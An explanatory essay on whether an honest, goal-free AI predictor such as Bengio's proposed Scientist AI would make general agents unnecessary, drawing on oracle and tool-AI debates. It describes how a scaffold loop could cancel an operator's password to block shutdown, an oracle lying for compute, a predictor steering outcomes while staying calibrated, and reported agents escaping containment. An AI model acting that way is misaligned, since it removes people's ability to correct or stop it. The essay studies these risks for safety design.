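# Would a trustworthy AI predictor make general AI agents unnecessary?

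## What is a trustworthy predictor, and what would it leave for people to do?

A trustworthy predictor is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that answers questions about the world with honest, calibrated probabilities and has no goals about what its answers bring about. Calibrated means that the probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. The predictor only answers questions. People decide what to do about the answers and do it themselves, an arrangement referred to here as human execution.

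The leading AI companies are building agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions to achieve a goal, adjusting to the results as they go. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and 2018 Turing Award winner, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. Nobody has yet demonstrated a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models. The design responds to the worry that current training methods give agents goals nobody chose, and that a capable enough agent with such goals could escape human control. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* gave the same explanation for a series of incidents in which agents had broken out of containment and launched cyberattacks.

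People can ask whether they would still need AI agents if they had a trustworthy predictor, even before one exists, because the answer depends mostly on the tasks. If people can't do a task with perfectly honest advice, they won't be able to do it with worse advice either. Assuming that the predictor works therefore shows what only an agent could add.

### Oracles and tools

The idea of an AI that only answers questions is older than LawZero. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published an analysis of "oracle AI", a system confined to answering questions, and of ways to keep it confined. They judged an oracle safer than an AI that is free to act, though still dangerous. The same year Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", using Google Maps as his example. The software works out a good route and displays it, and the driver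 decides whether to follow it. An agent could do the same calculation but would then drive the route itself.

Neither idea solves the problem that an oracle's answers change what people do. An oracle can therefore count as an agent that acts through its users, as Bengio and colleagues concede. If its developers reward it for accuracy over the long run, training will favour any strategy that makes the world easier to predict. In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio said such an oracle might lie in the short term to obtain more computing power, or to set people killing each other, since a world without people is easier to predict. Earlier researchers, he said, had assumed that an oracle would have to learn by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards for results, but Scientist AI drops that assumption.

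### How the Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories, meaning causal explanations written in ordinary or formal language, and gives each one a weight. The weight is proportional to how well the theory accounts for the observations, multiplied by a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of the theory. Ten extra bits of description cut the prior by a factor of 1,024. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. In principle it averages over all the theories T, weighted by their fit to the data D:

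$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

No computer could list every theory, so a neural network approximates the sum. The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and a planned drug trial has a 40% chance of seriously harming patients under one of them and no chance under the other. A system that settles on a single theory reports 40% or zero, depending on which theory it happens to choose. The average is 20%, which is high enough to stop the trial.

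Each query starts a fresh instance of the inference machine with no memory of earlier queries, and the same query always gives the same result, so there is no running record in which a goal could persist. A user can get round this with a scaffold, ordinary program code that feeds the outputs and new observations back in. Training also never rewards the system for what its answers cause. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this property consequence invariance. It rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and subtler feedback, such as picking whichever version of the predictor made the best forecasts after release. In the interview, Bengio compared the predictor to a climate model, which gives the same output whether or not its readers then act foolishly.

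Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. If voters trust the system enough, it could name either candidate as the winner of an election and be right. The 2025 paper deals with this by asking about a hypothetical world in which nobody sees the answer. In the 2026 version, the predictor estimates what would happen if a particular answer were published. If several answers would each come true once published, the surrounding code, not the predictor, chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

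The later paper also changes how the system learns from text. Today's language models learn to continue a passage as a person would, so they also reproduce the purposes people write with. LawZero would instead label almost every sentence in the training data as a communication act ("this source claimed x") and reserve a factual form for things like proofs, program outputs and direct measurements. The network has to explain why people made their claims. For any claim x, one candidate explanation must be that x is true, and the network must assign it a probability. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation may be that they belong to a group with a shared false belief. A user who asks a question in the factual form should get an estimate of the truth, whereas an ordinary model might imitate a typical speaker.

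### What the safety argument covers

The main result of the 2026 paper is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Dangerous here means that the predictor, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set threshold. A guardrail is a check that blocks an output or action when its predicted probability of harm is too high. The limit is a product of two numbers:

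$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor} \;\leq\; C \times R$$

All possible predictors can be sorted into bands by how badly they score on the training objective. R is the share of dangerous predictors in the band where that share is largest. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

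Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many false reassurances that agree with one another across many queries and users, and random errors are not consistent in that way. They expect C to be modest because nothing steers training toward the dangerous few when it gets no signal about consequences. Both expectations are reasonable, but the inequality is the easy part, and the argument depends on the values of R and C, which nobody has measured for a real system. The labelling of text is specified only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that they still need to test their premise that the factual form will carry over from mathematics to politics or psychology, where almost all the data are things people said. LawZero (2026), announcing the paper in July, described it as a formal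 case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

The argument also covers only one kind of failure, the growth of hidden goals inside the predictor. It doesn't cover honest mistakes. A predictor can meet the paper's definition of honesty and still be wrong because it has too little data or computing power, and the dataset may not contain enough information for anyone to recognise a particular hazard. Other risks outside the argument are the misuse of true answers by people with bad intentions, hostile queries built to fool the system, interactions between several predictors, and the safety of agents that people build on top of a predictor.

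Two of these exclusions matter a good deal to whether agents would still be needed. A trustworthy predictor can still be uncertain, and if it gives a probability of 50%, people may have to gather more evidence or act without it. A trustworthy predictor in one country also doesn't stop someone elsewhere from building an agent and releasing it.

The evidence for a working system so far consists mostly of plans. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero wanted to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. It also wanted to fine-tune larger existing models, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. Early experiments had already shown that it is hard to tell whether making a model more honest makes it less capable, because most openly available models seem to be overfitted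 to the standard benchmarks, so almost any further training lowers their scores. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a friendly account of the project in a Canadian magazine, reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

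### Agents, general and narrow

Bengio and colleagues define agency in the 2025 paper by three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to the system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have almost none. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to fit its data has no such preference, though it acquires one of a sort if its designers give one category double weight.

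The authors hold that an AI must have intelligence, goals and the ability to act to pose the danger of a loss of control. The Scientist AI has intelligence but no goals, and its only action is to return a probability. Another way to limit the danger is to allow goals and actions but confine the intelligence to one subject. A self-driving car, for example, steers toward a destination, but its intelligence is limited to driving. The 2025 paper accepts that people might operate such narrow agents safely, but cautions that some risk remains and that narrow systems could collude.

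A general agent can plan and act across almost all the tasks that people do. Narrow automation means a machine that acts by itself in one bounded domain, such as the protective relay that cuts off a faulty power line, a car's automatic emergency brake, or the driving software of a planetary rover. Some of these machines are agents by the three-property test, though a simple relay barely is. How much of the world a machine has to understand to do its job matters much more here than whether it counts as an agent. The claim that a task has to happen automatically is much weaker than the claim that it needs a general agent.

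### The people's share

Scientific research is the use worked out most fully in the 2025 paper, and it shows fairly well how work would be divided between the AI and people. The Scientist AI holds several competing theories. For any possible experiment, a program can use the AI's probabilities to estimate the information gain, which is how much the result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. If every theory predicts the outcome equally well, the gain is zero. If two equally likely theories make opposite predictions, the gain is one bit, which is enough to settle which of them is right. People then carry out or simulate the promising experiments, the results go into the data, and the cycle starts again.

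People would still do the laboratory work, decide which questions are worth answering, and decide how much risk is acceptable. Bengio describes the guardrail's threshold as a normative choice for society to make, one that should vary with the kind of harm. Outside the laboratory, people would have more left to do. A government could use a predictor to estimate how likely each of five ceasefire offers is to hold, but someone must still want the ceasefire, pick an offer, win over a reluctant cabinet and get the troops to withdraw.

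### What would count as a need

A function counts as a need for a general agent if its absence would be a serious loss and if a predictor, people and narrow automation together cannot supply it. This test is hard to meet, because people with good advice and a few simple machines may easily perform a function that neither unaided people nor a simple machine could perform alone. An arrangement that costs more or takes longer also still supplies the function, unless the delay makes it fail.

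Driving across a city is an easy case. The predictor gives a route and the probability of arriving by nine o'clock, and a person drives. If a child steps into the road, the driver has no time to read advice, so an emergency brake has to act by itself, but it uses only information about the few metres ahead. A driverless taxi replaces the driver altogether. This benefits passengers who cannot drive, although a human taxi driver provides the same journey for a higher fare. Driverless cars might also crash less often, in which case doing without them would be a serious loss. Even then, the journey requires only a system that can drive, not one that could also run a company or plan a war.

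Driving is an easy case partly because engineers know roughly what a car will meet. The brake works because someone could specify beforehand when it should fire. The claims for general agents deserve the most attention where nobody can specify beforehand what the system should do, and there is no time, or no way, to ask a person.

Bengio plans to go beyond a predictor and build agents too. He told 80,000 Hours that his earlier presentations had focused too much on the non-agentic side. His programme now begins with the predictor as a guardrail around the agents that companies already run, where it needs only to estimate the probability that a proposed action will do harm. *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, his invited talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, gives the same use as an example. The next step is an agentic Scientist AI built on the predictor, and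 LawZero lists such extensions among its current research.

A predictor that advises people leaves the acting to them, whereas one used as a guardrail leaves it to somebody else's agent and blocks only the agent's worst actions. In the interview, Bengio said he moved on to agents because people are demanding and building them. That demand doesn't show that any function would go unfilled without agents. The 2025 paper does contain one argument that agents may be needed. Near its end, Bengio and colleagues suggest that defending humanity against a rogue system may take a safe superintelligent agent.

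## When do predictions plus someone to carry them out amount to an agent?

Most real arrangements would fall somewhere between human execution and a general agent. Arrangements across this range can use the same predictor but differ in who holds the goal, who chooses the action and who can stop it.

A reservoir above a town illustrates the differences. Heavy rain is coming, and somebody has to decide when and how far to open the dam's gates. Water may pour over the top of the dam if they open too late, but opening too early floods fields downstream unnecessarily.

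### From advice to a closed loop

At one end of the range, an operator asks the predictor how likely the water is to top the dam if she opens two gates at noon, and it returns 4%. She asks about opening three gates and about waiting until evening, then decides and opens the gates herself. She supplies the goal, the options and any other considerations, such as concern for the farmer downstream, and the gates stay where they are unless she acts.

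Thinking of options is slow, so her employer may have a programmer write a scaffold that queries the predictor about every gate setting, ranks the settings and shows her the best one with a button to approve it. She can still stop any step by not approving it. But the programmer has to define "best", perhaps as the lowest expected cost of damage. The ranking rule then encodes a goal that may differ from the operator's, and it also determines which options she sees.

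With a pre-authorised response, people decide in advance what will be done. For example, the water board might agree in spring that gate two will open fully if the water level passes 312 metres, and install a float switch to open it. The board has the goal and has chosen the action, so the switch determines only when the gate opens. The board can cancel the rule beforehand, though perhaps not in the minute after the switch trips. The predictor could replace the float switch, so that the gate opens when the predicted probability of overtopping exceeds 20%. A very general system would then control the trigger, but it could only open that one gate.

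In narrow automation, a controller reads the level every few seconds and moves the gates to hold it near a number that an engineer typed in. That number is the goal, and the controller selects every movement. The operator can switch to manual control, but if she does nothing, the gates keep moving, whereas with the approval button they would stay still.

At the far end, a scaffold stores a goal as a line of text, such as "keep the town dry at the lowest cost". It queries the predictor about which action would best serve that goal, carries out the action, records the result and repeats the process. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent in this way, deliberately or by accident. If the program can send email and spend money, the best next step might have nothing to do with gates. It might be to hire lorries, pay a farmer for permission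 to flood a field, or lobby the water board for a higher dam. People can stop the program only if they notice in time and have access to the computer it runs on.

### Why the loop is an agent when the predictor isn't

The loop has all three properties that define agency in the 2025 paper, though each comes from a different part. The predictor supplies the intelligence; the email account, bank account and gate motors supply the affordances; and the line of text supplies the preference for one outcome over another. Bengio and colleagues hold that goal-directedness also requires a persistent state to keep track of the goal from one step to the next. The predictor has no memory between queries, but the scaffold's records store the goal. The paper similarly notes that a language model that has learned only to continue text has no goal of its own, but a program can use it in a goal-directed way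 by writing the goal into the text at every turn.

Such a loop could become dangerous without a single dishonest answer. At each step the scaffold selects the action $a$ that gives the goal $G$ the highest probability, given the records so far, $h$:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; P(G \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$$

Here do(a) means carrying out the action, as opposed to learning that it happened. Suppose a plan has a 95% chance of success if nobody interrupts it, but there is a 10% chance that the operator will shut the program down first, in which case the goal fails. The plan's overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Adding a first step that cancels the operator's password, so that the operator can't shut the program down, raises this to 95%. The predictor reports both figures correctly, and the scaffold chooses the plan with the higher one. This happens because the scaffold ranks plans by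 their chance of success, and it doesn't require any part of the system to fear being switched off.

A search over actions also tends to find the predictor's mistakes. An operator who asks about three gate settings will rarely encounter a serious error, but a program that ranks a million possible actions will tend to put the ones the predictor overrates at the top. The 2025 paper calls these "false treasures", and Bengio and colleagues expect a proper treatment of uncertainty to reduce them.

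The same loop is much less alarming if it can only set gate positions. It is then narrow automation with an unusually good forecaster. It becomes a general agent when it can act in many domains and use a predictor that forecasts well in all of them.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even when its predictor is not, and they design for this. They would put whatever agency a system needs into scaffold code that people can read, and use the predictor as a guardrail on what the code does. The scaffold must make every selection by explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the option with the lower predicted probability of harm. One of their sample definitions of harm covers the cancelled password, because it includes actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. The guardrail would compare the probability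 of that harm with and without the action, and block the action if the difference was too large.

A goal written in the code is a considerable improvement on one that an agent acquired in training, which nobody can point to. An auditor could read the line about keeping the town dry and ask why it leaves out the farmer. But the auditor would learn little from the code about what the loop will do, because almost all of the plan comes from the predictor's answers, one step at a time.

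The guardrail has its own limits. When it blocks an action, the system does nothing, and Bengio and colleagues note that their analysis assumes this is the cautious choice. Doing nothing isn't cautious when a reservoir is filling up, so somebody must specify a safe default action in advance. Small risks can also add up. If each step could raise the odds of harm by 1%, a thousand steps could multiply the odds by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues treat a limit on the total risk as a separate condition that designers must check or assume, and suggest that designers might divide a fixed risk budget across the whole run.

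### A reader who never reads

Karnofsky's case for tools rests on the difference between calculating which action to take and carrying it out. He made it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a forum user reposted the passage as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In his account, a tool calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, based on an existing set of data, and then summarises the calculation for the user. An agent does the same calculation but then executes A. Programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, so they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe the resulting program as wanting anything, and he saw no reason to expect its summaries to deceive.

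The distinction between tools and agents describes software well, and it implies that very little code separates the two. Karnofsky himself expected people to relax the boundary in places. Once they had seen that a tool's proposals for collecting data worked as intended, they could let it skip their review of specific steps.

Suppose the dam operator stops reading her screen and presses the approve button whenever it lights up. The software is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because it only reports. But she and the program together execute A, and an engineer could replace her with a wire without changing how the gates move. She adds only some delay and the possibility that she will one day refuse. A reader of the repost made the same point with a joke about a program whose goal is peace on earth. It ends by displaying "press Enter for achieving peace", and two years later only the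 crickets are left. Karnofsky's tool is safe only if its user sometimes refuses, and nothing in the program can guarantee that she will.

Following advice without thinking doesn't always make a person part of an agent, though. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain passes 50% follows every forecast, but she picked the rule, and nobody selected the forecast for what it would make her do. A recommended action, by contrast, is selected by a search for whatever best serves P, so someone who carries out every recommendation without checking it is acting on the results of that search.

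Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied to Karnofsky the same year. A later forum post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, lists two of his main points, that tool AI is far from trivial and that it isn't obviously the way people should or will develop general AI. On the first point, Yudkowsky argued that the summary is much harder to produce than it sounds. If someone asks a chess program why it moved a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planning program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human can verify the claim by thinking it through. A program that chooses what to tell the user has to model what she will believe afterwards, and choosing words for their effect on someone's mind is already close to acting. On the second point, he observed that most software acts without asking permission first,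 as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture.

Much of the first point would not apply to a trustworthy predictor, since its training never rewards an answer for its effect on the user. Such a predictor would also address an older objection from Yudkowsky, quoted by Karnofsky, that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. Training a Scientist AI does involve a target, but that target is the correct probability for each question, regardless of what people then do with it.

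Even an operator who reads the reasons for a recommendation may not be able to follow them, and is then in much the same position as one who doesn't read them. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress on saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. When the operator doesn't read the reasons, they gain time and an occasional chance to refuse. That helps somewhat if mistakes show up early in the river, but very little if they stay hidden in the reasoning. We would need evidence to know how often people in such jobs stop checking.

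Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 analysis of oracles, extended the argument in *Tools want to become agents*. A good plan makes the best use of the user's resources, and the AI is one of them. So for almost any goal, the best plan a tool could offer is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, as an operator who approves everything unread already does. Armstrong regards such reliance as an indirect way of making the tool an agent.

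A commenter on the post objected that a tool instructed to make a million paperclips and then stop would not create an agent that keeps making them. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool but not what the plan contains. Another reply defended the argument with a toy example but left open how far it applies to real systems.

Armstrong also thought that a tool might conceal what its plan would do, depending on the preferences its designers gave it. A trustworthy predictor has no such preferences, so this concern doesn't apply to it. The rest of his argument still applies, but less strongly. Suppose the operator's scaffold ranks ways of protecting the town by the predictor's honest estimates of success, which are 80% if she approves each step and 88% if the program runs by itself. Letting the program run by itself then ranks first. She can weigh the gain of eight percentage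 points against the loss of control only if she reads the recommendation. Otherwise she will approve it like all the others, and the program will then need no more approvals.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

When a predictor's answer affects the outcome it predicts, somebody may have to choose which answer to give. Humans may therefore not make every choice, even if an operator asks the questions and does the thinking and acting herself.

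Suppose a bank's depositors read the predictor's forecast of a bank run. If the forecast is below 50%, most of them stay calm, and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is above 50%, they hurry to withdraw their money, and the chance is 90%. A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because publishing it leads to a 10% chance, but forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be correct. Honesty doesn't determine which of these two the predictor publishes, and the bank's survival may depend on which one it is.

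In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues state the condition for a forecast $q$ to remain correct after publication. It must equal the predictor's own estimate of the event, given that $q$ is what people read:

$$q = P(\text{run} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q))$$

The bank example has two solutions, but some cases have none. Suppose a forecast of at least 50% for a traffic jam sends drivers elsewhere and cuts the chance of a jam to 20%, while any lower forecast leaves the chance at 80%. Any forecast is then wrong once drivers have seen it. The paper proposes publishing the number with roughly the smallest error, which here is 50% and still 30 points off.

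An example in the same paper shows how much power this freedom could give a predictor. A point moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast of the chance of a step to the right sets the actual chance, anywhere from 25% to 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor that favoured one position could steer the point toward it while remaining perfectly calibrated. Consequence invariance, the rule that training must ignore the effects of the predictor's answers, is meant to prevent this. Bengio and colleagues show that a predictor which treats mirror-image futures alike cannot pull the point toward a position on the right without pulling it equally toward the matching position on the left. However, the symmetry still permits a steady pull toward the centre, because the centre is its own mirror image.

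The 2025 paper's remedy is to ask the predictor about an imagined world in which nobody sees its answer. Suppose that in this world, depositors who had only rumours to go on would start a bank run with a probability of 60%. The predictor then has a single honest answer and no means of steering the outcome, but once someone publishes 60%, the real probability becomes 90%. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a second copy of the predictor to withhold any forecast whose influence would break ethical guidelines, for example by swaying an election. A bank regulator might then get no answer when she most needed one.

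This remedy makes an adviser less useful, because people consult an adviser in order to act on the answers. A mayor who asks how many people a flood will kill wants to save them. An estimate for a world in which nobody saw it gives the death toll without the forecast, not the toll after she reads it and orders an evacuation. She can avoid much of the problem by including the action in her question and asking how many people will die if the town orders an evacuation at six o'clock. The answer will hold as long as the forecast affects events only through her order. This works well for one official with a confidential report, but badly for the bank, where thousands of depositors read the forecast and decide separately. The imagined world also becomes less like the real one as people come to rely on the predictor. If every bank consults it daily, a world without its influence is one in which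 all the banks have lost their main adviser.

Bengio and colleagues consider forecasts more accurate when they meet the 2026 paper's condition. For the bank, only 10% and 90% meet it, and a rule that selects the forecast with less predicted harm would pick 10%. Almost everyone would approve, but this is still a choice between outcomes, made by whoever wrote the rule. A similar rule for choosing between two self-fulfilling election forecasts would let its author decide who wins.

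### Easier to build, needed or not

A trustworthy predictor would remove most of the work of building an agent. The hard part is knowing what each possible action would lead to, and the predictor could forecast that on almost any subject. A developer would then need to add only a goal, a loop and access to some accounts. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern notes that people can misuse even a safe and successfully confined oracle. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* quotes his argument that AIs that only support humans will be less intelligent and efficient than agents. If he is right, people would also have commercial reasons to build agents.

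Whoever runs the predictor can also put a guardrail on its answers, as the 2025 paper proposes. The guardrail could block a request for a weapon design, but it would be less able to detect an agent, because a question about the safest gate setting looks the same whether it comes from the operator or from an automated loop. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures alone cannot deal with these dangers, and they call for legislation and international treaties as well. Karnofsky likewise thought the right response to programmers who might unleash an agent to gain power was security that stops them.

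A working predictor could therefore lead to more agents, even if people didn't need them. Their spread would show only that they were easy to make and that somebody wanted them. To show that agents are needed, someone would have to find a task that people can't manage with the predictor's advice, an approval button, rules agreed in advance and machines as limited as a gate controller.

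## How much can people achieve with a predictor's advice alone?

Scientific research is a reasonable test of how much people can achieve with a predictor's advice alone. Researchers sometimes have to run thousands of experiments, and each result affects what they should do next. An agent could propose an experiment, run it, and use the result to propose another. If people can do as well with a system that only answers questions, they can probably manage most other work that isn't urgent.

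### Choosing the next experiment

Bengio and colleagues proposed a research cycle in 2025 in which the step that looks most like an agent's work is choosing the experiment. They reduce this choice to calculating the expected information gain.

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely theories carry one bit of it, and a theory that is certainly right carries none. The expected gain from an experiment e is the entropy now, minus the average entropy that will remain once the outcome o is in:

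$$\text{gain}(e) = H(T) - \sum_o P(o \mid e)\, H(T \mid o, e)$$

Suppose patients with some disease have too little of an enzyme. Either the shortage causes the disease or the disease causes the shortage, and the predictor gives each theory a 50% chance. Researchers could restore the enzyme in sick mice, which would recover with a probability of 0.9 if the shortage causes the disease and 0.1 if it doesn't. Either result would raise one theory to 90% and cut the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, a gain of about 0.53 bits. They could instead survey the patients' relatives for low enzyme levels, which they would find with a probability of 0.6 if the shortage causes the disease and 0.4 if it doesn't. Either result would raise one theory only to 60%, a gain of about 0.03 bits. Researchers would need the majority result of about 40 independent surveys to pick the right theory 90% of the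 time, which the mouse experiment achieves in one run.

The calculation uses four probabilities from the predictor and a few lines of arithmetic. The program needs no goal beyond reducing uncertainty about the two theories.

Finding good candidates is harder, because nobody can list every possible experiment. Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to propose experiments, with more informative ones proposed more often. It is trained using the predictor instead of laboratory experiments. After each proposal, a program draws a theory at random according to its probability, then draws an outcome from what that theory predicts. It divides the outcome's probability under that theory by its average probability over all the theories, and the score is the base-2 logarithm of the result. If the program draws the theory that the shortage causes the disease, a recovery in the mice scores log₂(0.9/0.5),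 or 0.85 bits, and a failure to recover scores log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. Under that theory, recoveries come up nine times as often as failures, so the average is 0.53 bits, the same as before. Another neural network learns to estimate these averages, so the program doesn't have to draw many outcomes for every proposal.

A search for informative experiments can lead to dangerous ones. For example, the quickest way to learn whether a virus spreads between people might be to release it. Bengio and colleagues would therefore use the predictor as a guardrail on the generator's proposals. They also worry about experiments that seem informative because they tamper with the source of the information, such as the measuring instrument. They would forbid these experiments and have the predictor treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

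Information gain also doesn't measure how useful the knowledge is. If both theories about the enzyme imply the same treatment, the result of the mouse experiment won't change any patient's care. Other steps, such as growing protein crystals for X-ray imaging, yield no information themselves but make later experiments possible. A program that looks only one experiment ahead would rank growing the crystals last. A better program could search over sequences of experiments. The head of the laboratory could also overrule the ranking, since she knows why she wants the crystals and is making the decision anyway.

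### Work that comes in slow steps

Advice suits research partly because people's decisions are rarely the slowest part of it. If a mouse study takes six months and the team spends a day choosing the next one, an agent that chose instantly would still have to wait for the study, and would save about half a percent of the time. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes tests in the biomedical sciences as slow, costly and only partially informative.

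Some scientific problems don't even need a general predictor. Bengio and colleagues cite protein structure prediction as the best-known advance from AI systems specialised in one science. They add that most investigations stay within a single field, so a network that covers only that field may be enough, perhaps after learning from a more general predictor.

Much of medicine follows the same pattern as research. A doctor can ask the predictor how likely each diagnosis is and which test would best distinguish them, and a patient can learn the odds of surviving an operation before agreeing to it. Engineers can ask how likely a bridge is to fail in a flood, change the design and ask again before construction begins. In both fields, the work naturally pauses between steps, which gives people time to think.

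K. Eric Drexler (2019) makes the most general version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, in which one system might translate, another design proteins and another criticise the designs. In an Alignment Forum glossary entry, Sotala (2020) describes a service as a system that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. Superintelligent translation would count as a service, even if the system had to know a lot of history and engineering. Because developing new services is itself a service, the collection could grow until it covered everything a general agent could do. Drexler concludes that general agents would then offer "no compelling value".

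Drexler applies the idea to cancer research. Earlier writers on AI safety had warned that an agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that developers have no reason to treat cancer research as one task for one system. Scientists develop techniques and run experiments, managers allocate money, competitors review proposals, physicians and patients choose treatments, and regulators supervise. Separate AI systems could help with the technical and managerial jobs or take them over. Law and institutional rules usually require human oversight of clinical practice and of experiments on living subjects, so Drexler counts that oversight as part of the task. AI could make the oversight easier, for example by describing a research proposal in terms of its likely effects on people.

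Drexler says that engineering design divides up in a similar way, and he regards human supervision of it as a source of value. This seems right, since a town's residents may discover that they care about the view when they see three designs for a bridge.

On policy, Drexler mainly argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. People setting high-level strategy usually have time to choose between them. Suppose a health minister wants to fund a malaria programme. The predictor estimates that plan A would save 900 lives for $40 million, plan B 800 lives for $50 million, and plan C 1,200 lives for $90 million. A scaffold can discard plan B, because plan A saves more people for less money. It can then show the minister the other two without deciding whether 300 more lives are worth another $50 million. Drexler recommends this approach, which discards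 only the options that another option beats on every count. It leaves most of the judgement about what is "best" to the minister, whereas the scaffold at the dam had to encode somebody's idea of it.

Drexler rejects general agents, but his argument doesn't support leaving all action to people, because many of the AI services he describes take actions themselves. Some are agents with bounded tasks, and he expects automation to reach nearly all the technical work in a laboratory. He also concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

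His picture of many specialised systems now looks dated, because one large language model can translate a paper, write code and criticise a research proposal. A trustworthy predictor would be at least as general. But people can still ask a general system for one piece of a task at a time. The minister's predictor may have the knowledge to run the whole malaria programme, but she has asked it for only three estimates.

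### Would a predictor that never acts know less?

Drexler assumes that other systems can match a general agent's abilities, but Gwern thinks they can't. Besides his economic argument for agents, he argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent, so a tool will have less knowledge than an agent built with the same technology. This is a serious objection even to an honest predictor, because with less knowledge it gives vaguer answers, which are less useful to the people who rely on them.

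Gwern starts with what he calls a trivial proof that agents can do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose only to answer questions, which makes it a tool, so it matches the tool where acting is useless and can do better where acting helps. This requires the agent to have enough data to learn when to stop acting and to look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. Gwern grants that someone could accept the proof and still believe that the best tools and the best agents are equally intelligent.

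Most of his essay therefore explains why the gap should be large. A program that learns to recognise animals from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat may end up labelling everything a dog. It would do better with 50 of each, and better still if it could choose the pictures it would learn most from. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning, and in simple problems it greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose that a drug is harmless up to some dose and toxic above it. Researchers who try doses at random need about a thousand tests to find the threshold to within a thousandth of the range. If they always test the middle of the remaining interval, they need about ten. Gains in real experiments are usually smaller. Gwern mentions improvements of 50% or more from designs that concentrate on whatever is hard to measure.

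Some skills may be impossible to learn from a passive record. Gwern's example is a robot arm learning to grip an object. Random movements almost never produce a successful grip, so even a large dataset of them contains almost nothing to imitate. The arm has to try its best guess, improve it and try again. Human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so data from them don't show what happens after such a mistake. A tool trained only on those data may fail badly outside routine cases.

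Gwern admits that these agents are harder to build, can take much more computing power to train, and must use some of the data to learn how to choose. He still expects their advantage to grow as datasets get bigger and tasks get harder.

### Who has to choose the data?

The tool in Gwern's comparison makes its best guess from a fixed dataset. He accepts that people can collect more data for it, but expects them to collect more of the kind it already has. Researchers with a predictor can do better, because they can ask it what to collect. In the drug example, if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, a test in the middle has the highest expected information gain, at one bit, compared with 0.47 bits for a test a tenth of the way along. The researchers get the full benefit of active learning from a rule that refers only to where the threshold is.

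Many of the actions on Gwern's list also take place entirely inside a computer, such as attending to one part of an input, computing for longer on a hard question, and choosing the number of layers in a network. A predictor can do all of these. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that developers could in principle use reinforcement learning to tune the training settings, because the system would still work only with a static dataset.

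In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address a closely related objection, that a competitive AI would have to run experiments, ask questions and adapt as it went along. They reply that the system as a whole can do these things while the predictor inside it does not. People or scaffold code search the databases, run the simulations and carry out the experiments. They then include the results in the predictor's next question, and can also add them to the dataset for a later training run. Training must still ignore the effects of the predictor's answers. If developers train a component to decide which database to search, they must judge it by how much it improves the accuracy of predictions, not by its effects in the world.

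These rules limit how a predictor can learn from new results. An agent can adjust its behaviour after each of a million attempts, whereas a predictor gets new results only when they are included in a question or when it is next trained. The difference is negligible for ten drug tests but large for the robot arm, where the sensible answer is probably to train a separate controller, a very narrow agent that can only move the arm.

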